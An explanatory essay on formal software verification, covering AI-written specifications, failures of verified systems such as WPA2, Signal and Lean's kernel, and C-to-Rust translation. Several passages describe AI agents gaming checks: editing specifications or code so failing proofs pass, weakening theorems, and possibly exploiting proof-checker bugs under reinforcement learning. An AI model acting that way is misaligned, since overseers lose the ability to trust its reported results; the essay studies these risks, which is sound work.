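An access policy can cover a site of any size, because its length depends on the number of roles and exceptions, not the amount of code. It doesn't cover whether the amounts on an invoice are right. Somebody also has to decide whether support staff may open an invoice, and whether an accountant who changes jobs keeps access to old invoices.

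For office suites, most websites and most business systems, nobody has written the correct behaviour down in a usable form. When Galois asked clients for the specification of a very large system, some produced two slides and others 7,000 pages of semi-structured prose. A word processor's code does something to the page numbers when a user deletes a section break while tracking changes, but perhaps nobody ever decided what it should do.

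For very small functions, the specification is often no shorter than the code. In *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark of 189 small Lean tasks, the median specification has 4 lines and the median program 9, but the longest specification has 62 lines and the longest program 38. One task is to remove the item at a given position from a list. The program is a single library call, while the specification needs four lines: the position must exist, the result is one item shorter, earlier items stay where they are, and later items move up by one.

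### The argument that specifications do not exist

Galois, a company that verifies software, argues that most software has no specification to find. Its essay compares the compiler GCC with the browser Chrome. Verifying all of GCC would be absurdly expensive, but people know how to do it because Leroy's team has already verified a compiler. For Chrome, nobody could say what to prove. Galois suspects that verifying software with a good specification can be expensive but is never difficult.

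According to Galois, the most useful specifications are mathematically clean and easy to reason about. They describe a system with a clear boundary, the people involved agree on them, and they change little when the system changes. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels have specifications like this, and they are where verification has succeeded. Most other systems grew by small additions, each with its own documents, tests and unwritten understandings, and these contradict one another. People cope because they can ignore the contradictions. When Galois reports that a system does one thing and its specification implies another, clients often reply that it doesn't matter, or that they changed it six months ago.

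The essay's title claims more than its evidence supports. Every program has at least one exact specification, its own code, but most programs lack one that is short enough to review and that their owners agree with. PDF lacks such agreement. A developer could define the format strictly and reject files that don't conform, but users would then lose access to documents they can open today. Galois also considers requiring engineers to start every system with a rigorous specification, but doubts that this would be worthwhile in most cases.

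The main reply is that security does not need a complete specification. A browser can be free of memory errors even if no one can define what a browser is. Its developers can also prove narrower properties, such as that a page from one site never reads another site's cookies. Galois accepts this, since its own example of a good specification is Rust's rule about memory errors. It also notes that most systems follow some formal specification in their core functions. Proving a partial specification rules out every attack that depends on breaking the stated property. The proof does not stop an attacker who uses the program as written, for instance by claiming the same refund twice from a shop whose refund rules nobody has specified.

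A second reply is to write specifications for the components that everybody shares. *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, in Communications of the ACM, proposes 8 to 10 "big" specifications that fit together, for components such as processors, operating systems and databases. It estimates the work at 100 to 120 person-years, or 10 to 15 for each specification. The two seL4 specifications took only half a person-year. This is probably largely because writing big specifications is, as the article puts it, "largely a social process", and the seL4 team was designing its own kernel and had few outsiders to convince. The plan would help specify the components a business system runs on, but not its business rules.

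### How well AI writes specifications

A specification can be too weak, accepting a program that does the wrong thing, or too strict, rejecting a program that does the right thing. Ye and colleagues illustrate both with the list task, where the position k must be less than the length of the list. For a list of five items, the valid positions are 0 to 4. A precondition of k < 4 is too weak, because it lets a program do anything when asked to remove the last item. A precondition of k < 6 is too strict, because it requires a correct result for position 5, which doesn't exist.

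In 2025 the best model on Verina, OpenAI's o3, avoided both errors in 52.3% of tasks on its first attempt. *CLEVER* (2025) used a harder test, in which a model had to prove its specification equivalent to a hidden one written by a person. The best result was 3 of 161 problems solved.

A year later, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three coding agents on the CLEVER problems. Over several runs, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 wrote defensible specifications for 159 of the 161 problems, but proved only 67 equivalent to the hidden versions. This was mainly because 80 of the hidden specifications were arguably wrong. CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted all 80 findings. The 159 figure is less certain because it rests on the agents' own judgment, which Sosso and colleagues inspected.

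The human errors were mostly slips in writing Lean, and one common slip was to write "and" where the author meant "if". Take a function that returns the largest item r of a list l:

```
l ≠ [] → IsLargest r l    -- if l is not empty, r is its largest item
l ≠ [] ∧ IsLargest r l    -- l is not empty, and r is its largest item
```

The second line is false for an empty list whatever the program returns, so no program can meet it. Claude rarely made this kind of mistake. Nearly all of its own errors were about meaning, and in most of them it left out a constraint.

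*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores. The best of six models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote acceptable Rocq specifications for 28% of 164 programming puzzles. But a specification passed only if Gemini could also prove that it accepted every correct example. When given specifications written by experts, Gemini completed these proofs for only 30% of them. The 28% therefore reflects Gemini's limits as a prover at least as much as the quality of its specifications.

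The results for distributed systems are weaker still. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), 25 open-weight models wrote descriptions in TLA+, a language for systems with many interacting parts. With the best of four prompting methods, 56 of 650 attempts passed an automatic check. The other three methods scored zero because of errors in running the checking tool, so those scores don't measure the models' ability.

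### Specifications that copy the bug

For deployed software, the code already exists and may be wrong. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with 903 incorrect C programs that people had submitted to programming contests. Three models received the problem statement and the faulty program, without being told it was faulty, and wrote a specification. If the specification is good, the faulty program should fail verification against it.

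Each model wrote a specification that matched the requirement for about a quarter of the programs. In 185 of the 2,709 attempts, the faulty program passed verification, 74 times because the specification was too weak and 111 times because the code had misled the model into specifying the bug as correct behaviour. GPT-5.5 wrote far more valid specifications than the two cheaper models but matched the requirement hardly more often, at 26%. Its real rate may be higher, because Wang and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes and could not classify a third of its answers.

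One of their correct programs shows why it is tempting to derive specifications from code. The program counts the cells in a diamond-shaped figure by returning 2n(n − 1) + 1 for a figure of order n. A figure of order 1 is a single cell, and each later order adds all the cells that share a side with the previous figure. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it wrote a specification that the result equals this formula, and the verifier accepted it at once. That proof shows only that the program computes its own formula, not that the formula gives the number of cells in the figure.

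When GPT-5.5 also saw the requirement, it specified the count step by step, with 1 cell for order 1 and 4(n − 1) more for each later order n. This specification is better, but the verifier failed to prove it because its automatic solvers could not do a short induction. If the formula holds for order n − 1, then order n has 2(n − 1)(n − 2) + 1 + 4(n − 1) cells, which equals 2n(n − 1) + 1. A modern proof agent could probably do this induction, so better provers remove one reason to prefer specifications copied from code.

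Retrying is also riskier for specifications than for proofs. A failed proof attempt only wastes time, but when verification fails, a model can make it pass by changing the specification to fit the bug. Wang and colleagues gave the models the verifier's errors and let them revise. The number of matching specifications rose from 220 to 291 and from 204 to 257 for the two cheaper models, but fell from 256 to 251 for GPT-5.5. A model can also silently change the program to fit its specification, and *Spec-Harness* (2026) warns that existing tools do not check for this.

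### How to check a specification

The simplest check is to test the specification on results already known to be right or wrong. In the list task, removing the item at position 2 (counting from zero) from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 should give 1, 2, 4, 5. Ye and colleagues also supply three wrong results. The result 1, 2, 4 is too short, 2, 2, 4, 5 changes an earlier item, and 1, 2, 4, 4 changes a later one. Each breaks exactly one line of the specification, so if that line were missing, the wrong result would pass.

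Proofs can test the specification for all inputs. For example, an agent can try to prove that a sorting specification allows at most one output for each input. If the specification only requires the output to be in order, this proof fails, because for the input 3, 1, 1 both the empty list and 1, 1, 3 are acceptable. An agent can also try to prove that at least one program can meet the specification. Trying to prove this would have exposed the mistaken "and" in the largest-item example.

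Testers can also plant bugs in a correct program and see whether the specification catches them. For example, a specification for sorting should reject a program that drops duplicates. Yang and colleagues changed operators in the puzzle solutions to produce ten wrong results for each puzzle. All the specifications that had passed the correct examples also seemed to reject the wrong results, but the evidence is weak because a model judged most rejections without a proof. Ganguly and colleagues plant errors in the specification instead. They ask one agent for statements that should be false, such as a claim with a missing precondition, and a separate agent tries to prove or refute each one. If the second agent proves one of these statements, the first agent was wrong about the program.

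People who can't read Lean can check a specification after a second model, which has not seen the original request, translates it back into prose. For the first attempt at sorting, an accurate translation would be "The output is in ascending order. It may have any length and contain any numbers." Most readers would notice that the output doesn't have to contain the same numbers as the input. But the translation may be wrong. If the specification resembles one for sorting, the model may describe a normal sort and leave out the flaw.

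Finally, several people or models can write the specification independently, and a prover can look for differences between the versions. This finds errors that ordinary verification misses. Sosso and colleagues report that their agents noticed only about half of CLEVER's flawed specifications while proving programs correct against them. Claude completed proofs against 34 of the flawed specifications. Comparing the flawed specifications with newly written ones exposed most of the flaws the agents had missed.

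Two versions of a specification can agree and still be wrong. CLEVER's test counts two specifications as equivalent if no program can meet either one, and Claude proved two worthless equivalences of this kind. Models trained on similar text may also write matching specifications because they share a misunderstanding.

### Would better AI close the gap?

AI is quickly getting better at one part of writing specifications, translating clear prose into logic. On CLEVER's own strict test, the best result rose from 3 problems to 67 in about a year, and faulty reference specifications account for most of the remaining failures. But the tests are easy in that every puzzle comes with a written description of a single small function, while business systems lack such a description.

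Even good descriptions leave choices open. In 13 of the 80 CLEVER problems with sound reference specifications, the description had a second defensible reading and Claude's specifications never matched the reference. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to list all the reasonable readings of each of the 105 problems, out of 161, that its second run had left unmatched. It wrote 290 specifications, but the number of problems matched in at least one run rose only from 62 to 67. A stronger model would face the same difficulty, because the descriptions don't specify which reading is intended.

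About half of the differences were over how a function should handle inputs at the edge of what is valid, such as an empty list. These cases matter for security. For example, the copy function was unsafe only when a packet's stated length exceeded the size of the buffer.

Better AI could still save people much of the work. It could read the code, tests and manuals, settle the obvious cases, and ask only where two reasonable readings lead to different behaviour. For the billing site, it could notice that the policy doesn't mention accountants who have changed jobs, but it would need someone at the company to say, or to have written down, what should happen to them. Galois writes that "Even Claude can't tell us what to want," so it expects that once proofs are easy to produce, verified compilers and microkernels will follow quickly and progress will then stall.

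The people who have to answer such questions often don't know either. Galois describes asking clients whether a specification should allow certain behaviours. The clients say they haven't thought about the first situation and don't know about the next, then ask how long the process will take.

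## How does software with a proof still fail?

When software with a valid proof fails, the error lies in something the proof did not cover. It may be in the specification, an assumption about the program's environment, unverified code used alongside the verified code, or the tools that checked or compiled the program.

### WPA2 and the reinstalled key

WPA2 was the standard security protocol for Wi-Fi networks in the 2010s. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005 researchers at Stanford University published a hand-written proof that this handshake keeps the key secret and assures each side that it is talking to the other. In 2017 *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, a paper by Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, showed how to break WPA2 anyway.

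When the device receives the handshake's third message, it installs the key and confirms with the fourth. If the fourth message gets lost, the access point resends the third and the device installs the same key again, which resets the counter that numbers its packets. WPA2 encrypts each packet by combining it with a keystream, a run of random-looking bits computed from the key and the packet's number. After the reset, the device therefore reuses old keystreams. An attacker can cause this by blocking the fourth message.

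```
ciphertext 1 = message 1 XOR keystream
ciphertext 2 = message 2 XOR keystream
ciphertext 1 XOR ciphertext 2 = message 1 XOR message 2
```

The keystream cancels out, so an attacker who can guess message 1 can read message 2 without learning the key.

The attack did not contradict the 2005 theorem, because the key stayed secret. The researchers had modelled how the two sides agree on a key but not how a device installs it, so the theorem did not limit how many times a device could install the same key.

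### Three attacks on the Double Ratchet

Analyses of the Signal protocol also left parts out, mostly because the full protocol was too complex for the tools. Its Double Ratchet derives new keys as a conversation goes on. Because messages can arrive out of order, a phone must store the keys of messages it has skipped, which makes its state much harder to analyse. *Automated formal analysis of Signal's Double Ratchet* (Cheval, Jacomme and Richards, 2026) compared nine earlier analyses and found that none covered this feature, which its own model includes. The work uncovered three attacks. The proofs took several person-months with ProVerif, a tool that searches for attacks on a symbolic model of a protocol.

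One attack exists only in the written specification. In simplified form, the specification decrypts a message like this:

```
decrypt(state, header, ciphertext):
    if header.key != state.their_key:
        ratchet(state, header)         # mix in a fresh secret
    state.chain, message_key = derive(state.chain)
    return open(message_key, ciphertext)
```

Before the first message arrives, the receiver's their_key and chain are both None, Python's value for "nothing". If an attacker sends a header whose key is also None, the two keys match, so the receiver skips the ratchet step and derives the message key from None. Anyone can compute that key and forge the first message. ProVerif found this automatically because the model followed the specification closely. Earlier analyses had missed it because they always combined the ratchet with the key exchange, which sets up the state differently.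 Cheval and colleagues found no real program with this flaw.

The other two attacks worked on libsignal itself. In one, the attacker pairs the opening of a new session with an encrypted message from an older one. The phone fails to decrypt the message with the new session, succeeds with the old one and then saves everything, including an unfinished state with a copy of a private key that it should later delete. In the other, the attacker replays a session's opening message with a public key altered without changing the shared secret. Libsignal rejected exact repeats of a key but not altered ones, so it created a second session with the same secret.

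Both attacks weaken forward secrecy, the protection of earlier messages. To exploit them, an attacker must later break into the device. Some sessions remain safe because they use extra one-time keys. The attack on the saved private key also requires breaking the protocol's post-quantum component. Signal fixed each flaw within about a week of the report.

None of the three attacks relies on messages arriving out of order, although that was the main feature earlier models lacked. The researchers found them by reading the specification literally and combining parts that others had studied separately. For the two attacks on libsignal, ProVerif showed only that an unfinished state or a repeated secret would be dangerous. The researchers then read the code to find out whether an attacker could cause either one.

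### Assumptions about networks, disks and processors

A distributed system runs on several machines that have to stay consistent even when messages are lost or a machine crashes. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested the code of three such systems with machine-checked proofs (IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi). They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

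"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" found 16 bugs in three verified systems, none of them in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the shim, the unverified code that connects a protocol to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. The proof of Chapar, one of the three systems, assumed that no message arrives twice, but the network could deliver duplicates, and a duplicate could make the stored data inconsistent. One of the tool bugs could make a failed check look like a success when the prover crashed.

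Such an assumption is fairly easy to test once someone has written it down. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests the boundary in ways such as sending duplicate packets and making system calls fail. It could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

Proofs also depend on the assumption that the processor reveals nothing beyond what its model describes. Attackers can obtain information the model leaves out by timing operations or by exploiting speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before determining whether they are needed and leaves traces in its caches.

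### The dispute over Cryspen's libraries

Cryspen's Rust library libcrux contains algorithms translated from HACL*, newer post-quantum algorithms that the company has partly verified, and hand-written code without proofs. In November 2025 a user reported that libcrux computed wrong results on some platforms. The following February, Symbolic Software, which audits cryptographic code, published *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), which covered this incident along with newly found flaws and questioned whether the field was overpromising.

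The new flaws were in unverified code. For example, hpke-rs numbered its messages with a 32-bit counter and used the number to choose a nonce, a value that must never repeat under the same key. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter silently returned to zero and the nonces repeated, the same flaw that WPA2 devices had. Few sessions last that long, but another flaw was easier to exploit. The library accepted certain malformed public keys that let an attacker force the shared secret to zero and predict the session's keys. A correctness proof for the cipher can't prevent either problem, because the cipher works as specified with whatever key and nonce the caller supplies.

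Karthikeyan Bhargavan, who helped develop HACL* and is now Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He described two of the bugs, both in unverified code, and acknowledged that he had introduced one himself, in a fallback that his test machines never ran. He argued that verified libraries need testing and review as much as any others, and that proofs let reviewers concentrate on the unverified parts. He wrote, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code," and invited people to look for some.

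Symbolic Software's response, *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", describes three errors in libcrux's specifications and proofs. The clearest is in the specification of decompression in ML-KEM, the post-quantum algorithm that SymCrypt also implements. Decompression turns a d-bit number x into a number below 3,329 by computing 3,329x / 2^d and rounding to the nearest whole number. To round this way, a program adds half the divisor to the numerator before dividing, then drops the fraction.

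```
Cryspen's specification:   (3329 * x + 1664)    / 2^d
The official standard:     (3329 * x + 2^(d-1)) / 2^d
```

The number 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down. It belongs in the compression formula, which divides by 3,329, and somebody probably copied it from there. With d = 1 and x = 1, the standard gives 1,665 and the specification gives 2,496. The post's claim that the two formulas disagree on every input ML-KEM uses is slightly exaggerated, because with d = 11 they disagree on fewer than a third of inputs.

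Another error was a missing step in the encryption specification. The third was a false lemma that 12-bit numbers always fit in a single bit. Cryspen's build never caught the lemma because, by default, it accepts the slowest modules without checking their proofs. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automatic run that checked those proofs, although the documentation listed the lemma's module as fully verified.

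These findings partly support both sides. In the two specification errors, the Rust code was right and the specification was wrong, so nobody had found a verified function that returned a wrong result. But a library's developers can't claim a proof they never ran. A proof attempt would have failed and exposed the mismatch, because no valid proof can show that a function returning 1,665 always matches a specification that requires 2,496. Symbolic Software is therefore mistaken in arguing that a completed proof would merely have shown the code correct against the wrong definition.

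*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) later put the total at 13 flaws, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. The platform bug had caused real decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet. Kobeissi, who works at Symbolic Software, found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but the two projects differed in how well they documented what they had proved and whether they ran the proofs automatically. By April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) had raised the count to 16 vulnerabilities across six of Cryspen's projects. These numbers come from one critic in a hostile dispute, though the decompression error is easy to check in the published code.

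### Fuzzing lean-zip

Software with a proof can still fail in ways the proof doesn't cover. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct. One main theorem states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. On its own, this theorem would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged, so it doesn't guarantee that files get smaller. Verified programs also depend on the software that runs beneath them, and a bug there can make them fail.

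*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing lean-zip, which means running it on huge numbers of malformed inputs to try to break it. The tester removed the theorems and documentation, then gave the code to a Claude agent, so that the agent would not assume the code was free of bugs and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with more than 105 million runs. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's verified code, but found two bugs outside that code.

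One bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files and had no theorems proved about it. The parser took the size of the compressed data from the header and tried to allocate that much memory without comparing it with the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header listed exabytes of data crashed the program.

The other bug was more serious because it was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. If n was 2^64 − 1, the sum was 2^64 + 23, which is too large for a 64-bit number and wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and tried to read up to 2^64 − 1 bytes into them, the same kind of buffer overflow as in the copy example. Lean (2026) fixed it in April.

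An attacker could trigger both bugs through the same unchecked size field. If somebody had stated and proved that the parser never requests more data than the file contains, neither attack would have worked through lean-zip, even with the faulty runtime.

### False proofs that Lean accepted

A bug in the kernel of a proof assistant could undermine every proof it checks. Ramana Kumar used AI assistance to produce a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, and published it on 25 July 2026. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, both accepted the disproof and reported no unusual axioms.

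The disproof was wrong. Kiran Gopinathan traced it to a kernel bug and reduced it to a short proof of False, the statement that never holds. A proof of False can be used to prove anything, including that an unsafe program is memory-safe. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) used the bug to prove that 0 = 1 and warned that an attacker could hide such an exploit in a package that other Lean projects import.

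For certain definitions, the kernel discarded an argument before checking it. Lean's front end checks that argument, but a program that runs during the build can send the definition straight to the kernel. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, another checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but accepted the disproof because of a different one, which its developers had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Lean4lean, a third checker, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, submitted a fix an hour after the report. Lean's developers warned that the exploit also worked against Comparator, the program that EasyProver uses to audit finished proofs.

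Brossard concludes that independent checking was not enough. The postmortem argues that it still works, because the disproof needed two unrelated bugs and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected it. The postmortem is more convincing about the value of a second checker, but lean4lean shows that two checkers with a common design can fail together. A cautious user therefore needs up-to-date checkers that different people designed separately.

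The Collatz bug was one of at least eight flaws that Lean's developers fixed between July and September, according to its release notes. Any of them could have let a false proof through. In July the developers reported that Patrick Hulin had found one with GPT-5.6 Sol. In August they listed four more, including the Collatz bug. In September they reported another three, which OpenAI's internal models had found, and nanoda accepted the false proof that exploited one of these three flaws. All three need specially constructed input, so they threaten people who check strangers' proofs more than people who write their own. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too.

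A proof that relies on compiled code can also be false even when the kernel has no bug. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a fault in a Lean function that extracts part of a string. When the part starts at an enormous position, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Trail of Bits used native_decide, the command that accepts a compiled program's answer, to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and from that "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem. Anyone who lists the theorem's axioms can see that it relies on native_decide. The SymCrypt proofs also use this command.

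### Do these failures discredit verification?

If proofs added little, flaws should turn up in verified code about as often as in the code around it. They do not.

| Software | Code with completed proofs | Specifications and proofs | Unverified code | Tools and runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi | 0 | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs, in Kobeissi's count | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
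| lean-zip | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

HACL* has a similar history. Bhargavan reports that in nine years its developers twice found an error in a specification and had to change the code as well as the proofs. Most of the bugs users reported were in the C stubs, short pieces of unverified code that, for example, handle differences between platforms. The stubs have 1,800 lines, just over 1% of the code, while the verified code produces 135,000 lines of C and assembly.

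The zeros in the table are partly a matter of definition, because when a proof is valid and the program still does something wrong, people will blame the specification, an assumption or a tool, never the verified code. The two HACL* cases would count as specification errors even though users had been running incorrect code. A more informative result is that specification errors are rarer than errors in unverified code in every project here where either occurred. But the counts are small, and reviewers who expect errors at the boundary will probably look there first.

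A fairer test runs the same inputs through verified and unverified code without favouring either. Csmith did this and found wrong-code bugs in the optimisation passes of every compiler it tested except CompCert. The lean-zip experiment comes close, but it searched for crashes and memory errors, which Lean's type system mostly prevents even in programs without theorems. A version of zlib in safe Rust might have done just as well, so the fuzzing is better evidence for memory-safe languages than for lean-zip's proofs.

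The evidence supports the claim that proofs remove most coding errors from the code they cover. It gives much less support to the claim that a product containing verified code is secure, because an attacker can target the unverified parts. The nonce bug in hpke-rs, for example, could expose messages even if every cipher it called were perfect. Developers therefore mislead users by calling a whole library verified when only some of its modules have proofs.

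### Which failures does AI make more common?

AI should reduce errors in unverified connecting code. People usually left shims, wrappers and parsers unproved because proofs took a lot of work and this code seemed unimportant. Agents can now write many of those proofs, as long as someone states what the code should do. Agents are also good at finding the remaining bugs, as the fuzzing of lean-zip and OpenAI's tests of the Lean kernel showed. But proofs that are easy to write may still take a long time to check, so developers will be tempted to skip slow modules, as Cryspen did.

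Specification errors may survive more easily when nobody reads the proofs. An expert who tried to prove Cryspen's decompression code correct would get stuck, compare the code with the specification, and find the wrong constant in the specification. An agent that can edit the code might instead make it return 2,496 to match the faulty specification, and the proof would then succeed. The official ML-KEM test cases would catch this change, but most software has no official test cases. An agent might also weaken the theorem, as happened when agents ported CompCert to Lean.

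AI also makes bugs in proof checkers more dangerous. A person writing an honest proof by hand would rarely hit a kernel bug by accident, and would probably notice if an absurd lemma passed. An agent may make thousands of attempts, and if its training rewards every accepted proof, it has an incentive to exploit the checker. De Moura wrote after the Collatz disproof, in a comment Brossard quotes, that "this is going to keep happening." In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two people bet on whether models will exploit such bugs. The one who bet yes argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and suspects that OpenAI's models may have found some of the bugs by accident during training. But Lean's developers attribute those finds to adversarial testing, which suggests that people were looking for the bugs.

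Having a program list what has not been proved would be a better and more practical defence against these failures than reading millions of lines of proof. The list would include unusual axioms, modules whose proofs the build skipped, and functions that appear in no theorem. In libcrux, it would have included the module with the false lemma, and in lean-zip, the archive parser.

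## Can existing software be verified or replaced?

For most software in use today, no one has proved a theorem about any of its functions. Its owners have four ways to change that.

| Route | What it needs | What most often stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Prove the existing source code | The source, a formal definition of its language, a specification | Overlapping pointers, threads, undefined behaviour |
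| Prove the compiled program | The binary, a formal model of the processor, a specification | Lost information about the data; new proofs for each build |
| Translate it into a safer language and prove the two versions equivalent | The source, formal definitions of both languages | Undefined behaviour; design flaws carry over |
| Write a new program from a specification | A specification that covers everything users need | Undocumented behaviour that users rely on |

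### Proving the source as it stands

Someone who proves existing code has to accept the way its programmers wrote it. In C, the main difficulty is pointers. This function looks as if it adds x to a total twice:

```
void add_twice(int *total, int *x) {
    *total = *total + *x;
    *total = *total + *x;
}
```

Suppose a function takes pointers to a total and to x, and adds x to the total twice. If the total is 10 and x is 3, the result is 16. But a caller may pass the same address for both. If that address holds 3, the first addition changes it to 6 and the second to 12, while adding 3 twice would give 9. The proof has to assume that the addresses differ, and every call then needs a proof that they do. A function with ten pointers has 45 pairs that might overlap. Rust's compiler rejects the overlapping call, which is why Aeneas can translate Rust into Lean functions without pointers.

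Threads cause a similar problem, because another thread may change a value between any two steps. Before an old program can be verified, someone has to work out how its threads coordinate.

Some old languages have no complete formal definition. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of COBOL, which banks and governments still use. Each vendor added its own extensions, and the developers of the GCC COBOL compiler warn that a compiler for the pure 1985 standard would reject most existing COBOL code. Researchers who tried to define the language formally in the 1990s covered only "40% of COBOL". Agents could now draft a definition for each dialect and test it against the vendor's compiler, but the definition would become part of the trusted computing base.

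Even for Rust, engineers usually start by verifying a small part of a program. The company Runtime Verification offers pilot projects in which two engineers work for four to eight weeks, typically on a single function or small module. Its tools can't translate calls to outside libraries, and they can translate generic functions only after someone specifies the types those functions work on. The company recommends formally verifying the critical core of a program and testing the rest.

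### Proving the compiled program

A proof about a program's binary doesn't require source code, so it is the only option when the source is lost. It also avoids most undefined behaviour. For example, the C standard doesn't define what happens when a signed addition overflows, but the processor's manual does.

However, the binary lacks information that the proof needs. In the copy function from the first section, the loop never uses cap, the size of the destination buffer, so the compiled loop contains no record of that size. Someone has to work out the size of each buffer in the program from the code that reserved its memory. The program may also compute the address of its next instruction as it runs, which makes it hard to find all the code.

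Agents could guess the missing facts and use failed proofs to find the wrong guesses. DeepMind's proof about Signal's binary doesn't test whether they can do this, because libsignal's source code is public. An owner without the source would also have trouble fixing any bug the proof attempt reveals, because somebody would have to repair the machine code by hand.

### What an equivalence proof preserves

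A translation proved equivalent to the original program gives the same output for every input. The original serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one. But the translation must then reproduce the original's mistakes too.

Wallach (2026), in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, used a short C program to show what a language model can do with old code. Rewritten as a function, it looks like this:

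```
int check(const char *input) {
    char buff[8];
    int success = 0;
    strcpy(buff, input);                  // copies any length
    if (strcmp(buff, "s3cr8tpw") == 0)    // 0 means they match
        success = 1;
    return success;
}
```

The password has eight characters, and C adds a zero byte to the end of every string, so even the correct password overflows the eight-byte buffer. The C standard doesn't define what the function does after an overflow. On shorter inputs it always returns 0. If the equivalence theorem covers only inputs for which the C is defined, a replacement that always returns 0 satisfies the theorem, even though nobody could log in with it.

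The theorem could instead use the compiled program as its reference. If the compiler has placed success just after buff in memory, a long input can overwrite success with a nonzero number. The function then accepts a wrong password, and a faithful translation would have to do the same.

Google's Gemini avoided both results when it translated Wallach's program. As a function, its Rust version is:

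```
fn check(input: &str) -> bool {
    input == "s3cr8tpw"
}
```

This is almost certainly what the programmer meant, but the model had to guess that. Suppose the owner repairs the C so that it compares inputs of any length correctly. A prover can then easily show that both versions accept only "s3cr8tpw". The design is still bad, because anyone with a copy of the program can find the password in it. A version that fixed this by rejecting the password would not be equivalent to the C, so the theorem rules out that repair.

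Researchers use both definitions of equivalence. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, counts a difference as an error only if the C is well defined for that input. Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026), in *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*, treat the compiled C program's output as correct, although their automatic scoring currently skips tests with known undefined behaviour. They consider a silent change in behaviour the worst outcome, but have not decided whether a translation should preserve the old behaviour or stop with an error.

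### Starting again from a specification

A new program can leave out the built-in password and any other features its owner doesn't want. The developers of seL4 and HACL* both wrote new code, which helped with their proofs. But a replacement also has to do what the old program's users expect, including things that aren't documented. For example, a company's backup script may search a program's output for one exact error message. If a new program used a clearer message, the backups would break even though the program met any reasonable specification.

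The way other programs call the software causes the same difficulty. miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that secures web connections, took ten years to develop. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, few people use it, partly because its functions differ from OpenSSL's, so applications would need rewriting. An agent could write a layer that imitates OpenSSL's functions, but the layer would have to reproduce many of OpenSSL's quirks, and someone would have to decide which of them are bugs.

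### TRACTOR and the translation of C

The largest public effort to translate old code is TRACTOR, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. It aims to translate C into Rust automatically, as well as a skilled Rust developer would (DARPA, *Translating All C to Rust*). Six teams began work in June 2025. One of them, from four universities, received $5 million (Barrett-Wilt, 2025, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*).

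MIT Lincoln Laboratory judges the translations by running the C and the Rust on the same inputs and comparing their outputs, error messages and return codes. Okhravi and colleagues state that this tests equivalence but does not prove it. They also check how much unsafe Rust each translation contains, but raw counts can mislead. One team's translation contained a safe function that nothing called, next to an unsafe wrapper that performed the whole task itself.

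*ORBIT* (2026) reports that the six teams' average success rate on the first set of 150 C programs was 82.2%, with results ranging from 48.0% to 98.7%. ORBIT itself, a separate translation system, had one failure because some results differed slightly from the original program's. C's power function converts its inputs to 64-bit numbers before calculating, but ORBIT used a Rust function that calculates in 32 bits.

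The second set has 80 projects of 150 to 3,000 lines. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) reports the results of translating them with Intel's tool. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 73 projects passed all their tests, and 75 did when the model received test results as it worked. With GPT-5.4, those test results raised the number from 63 to 70. Some of the projects had only one test.

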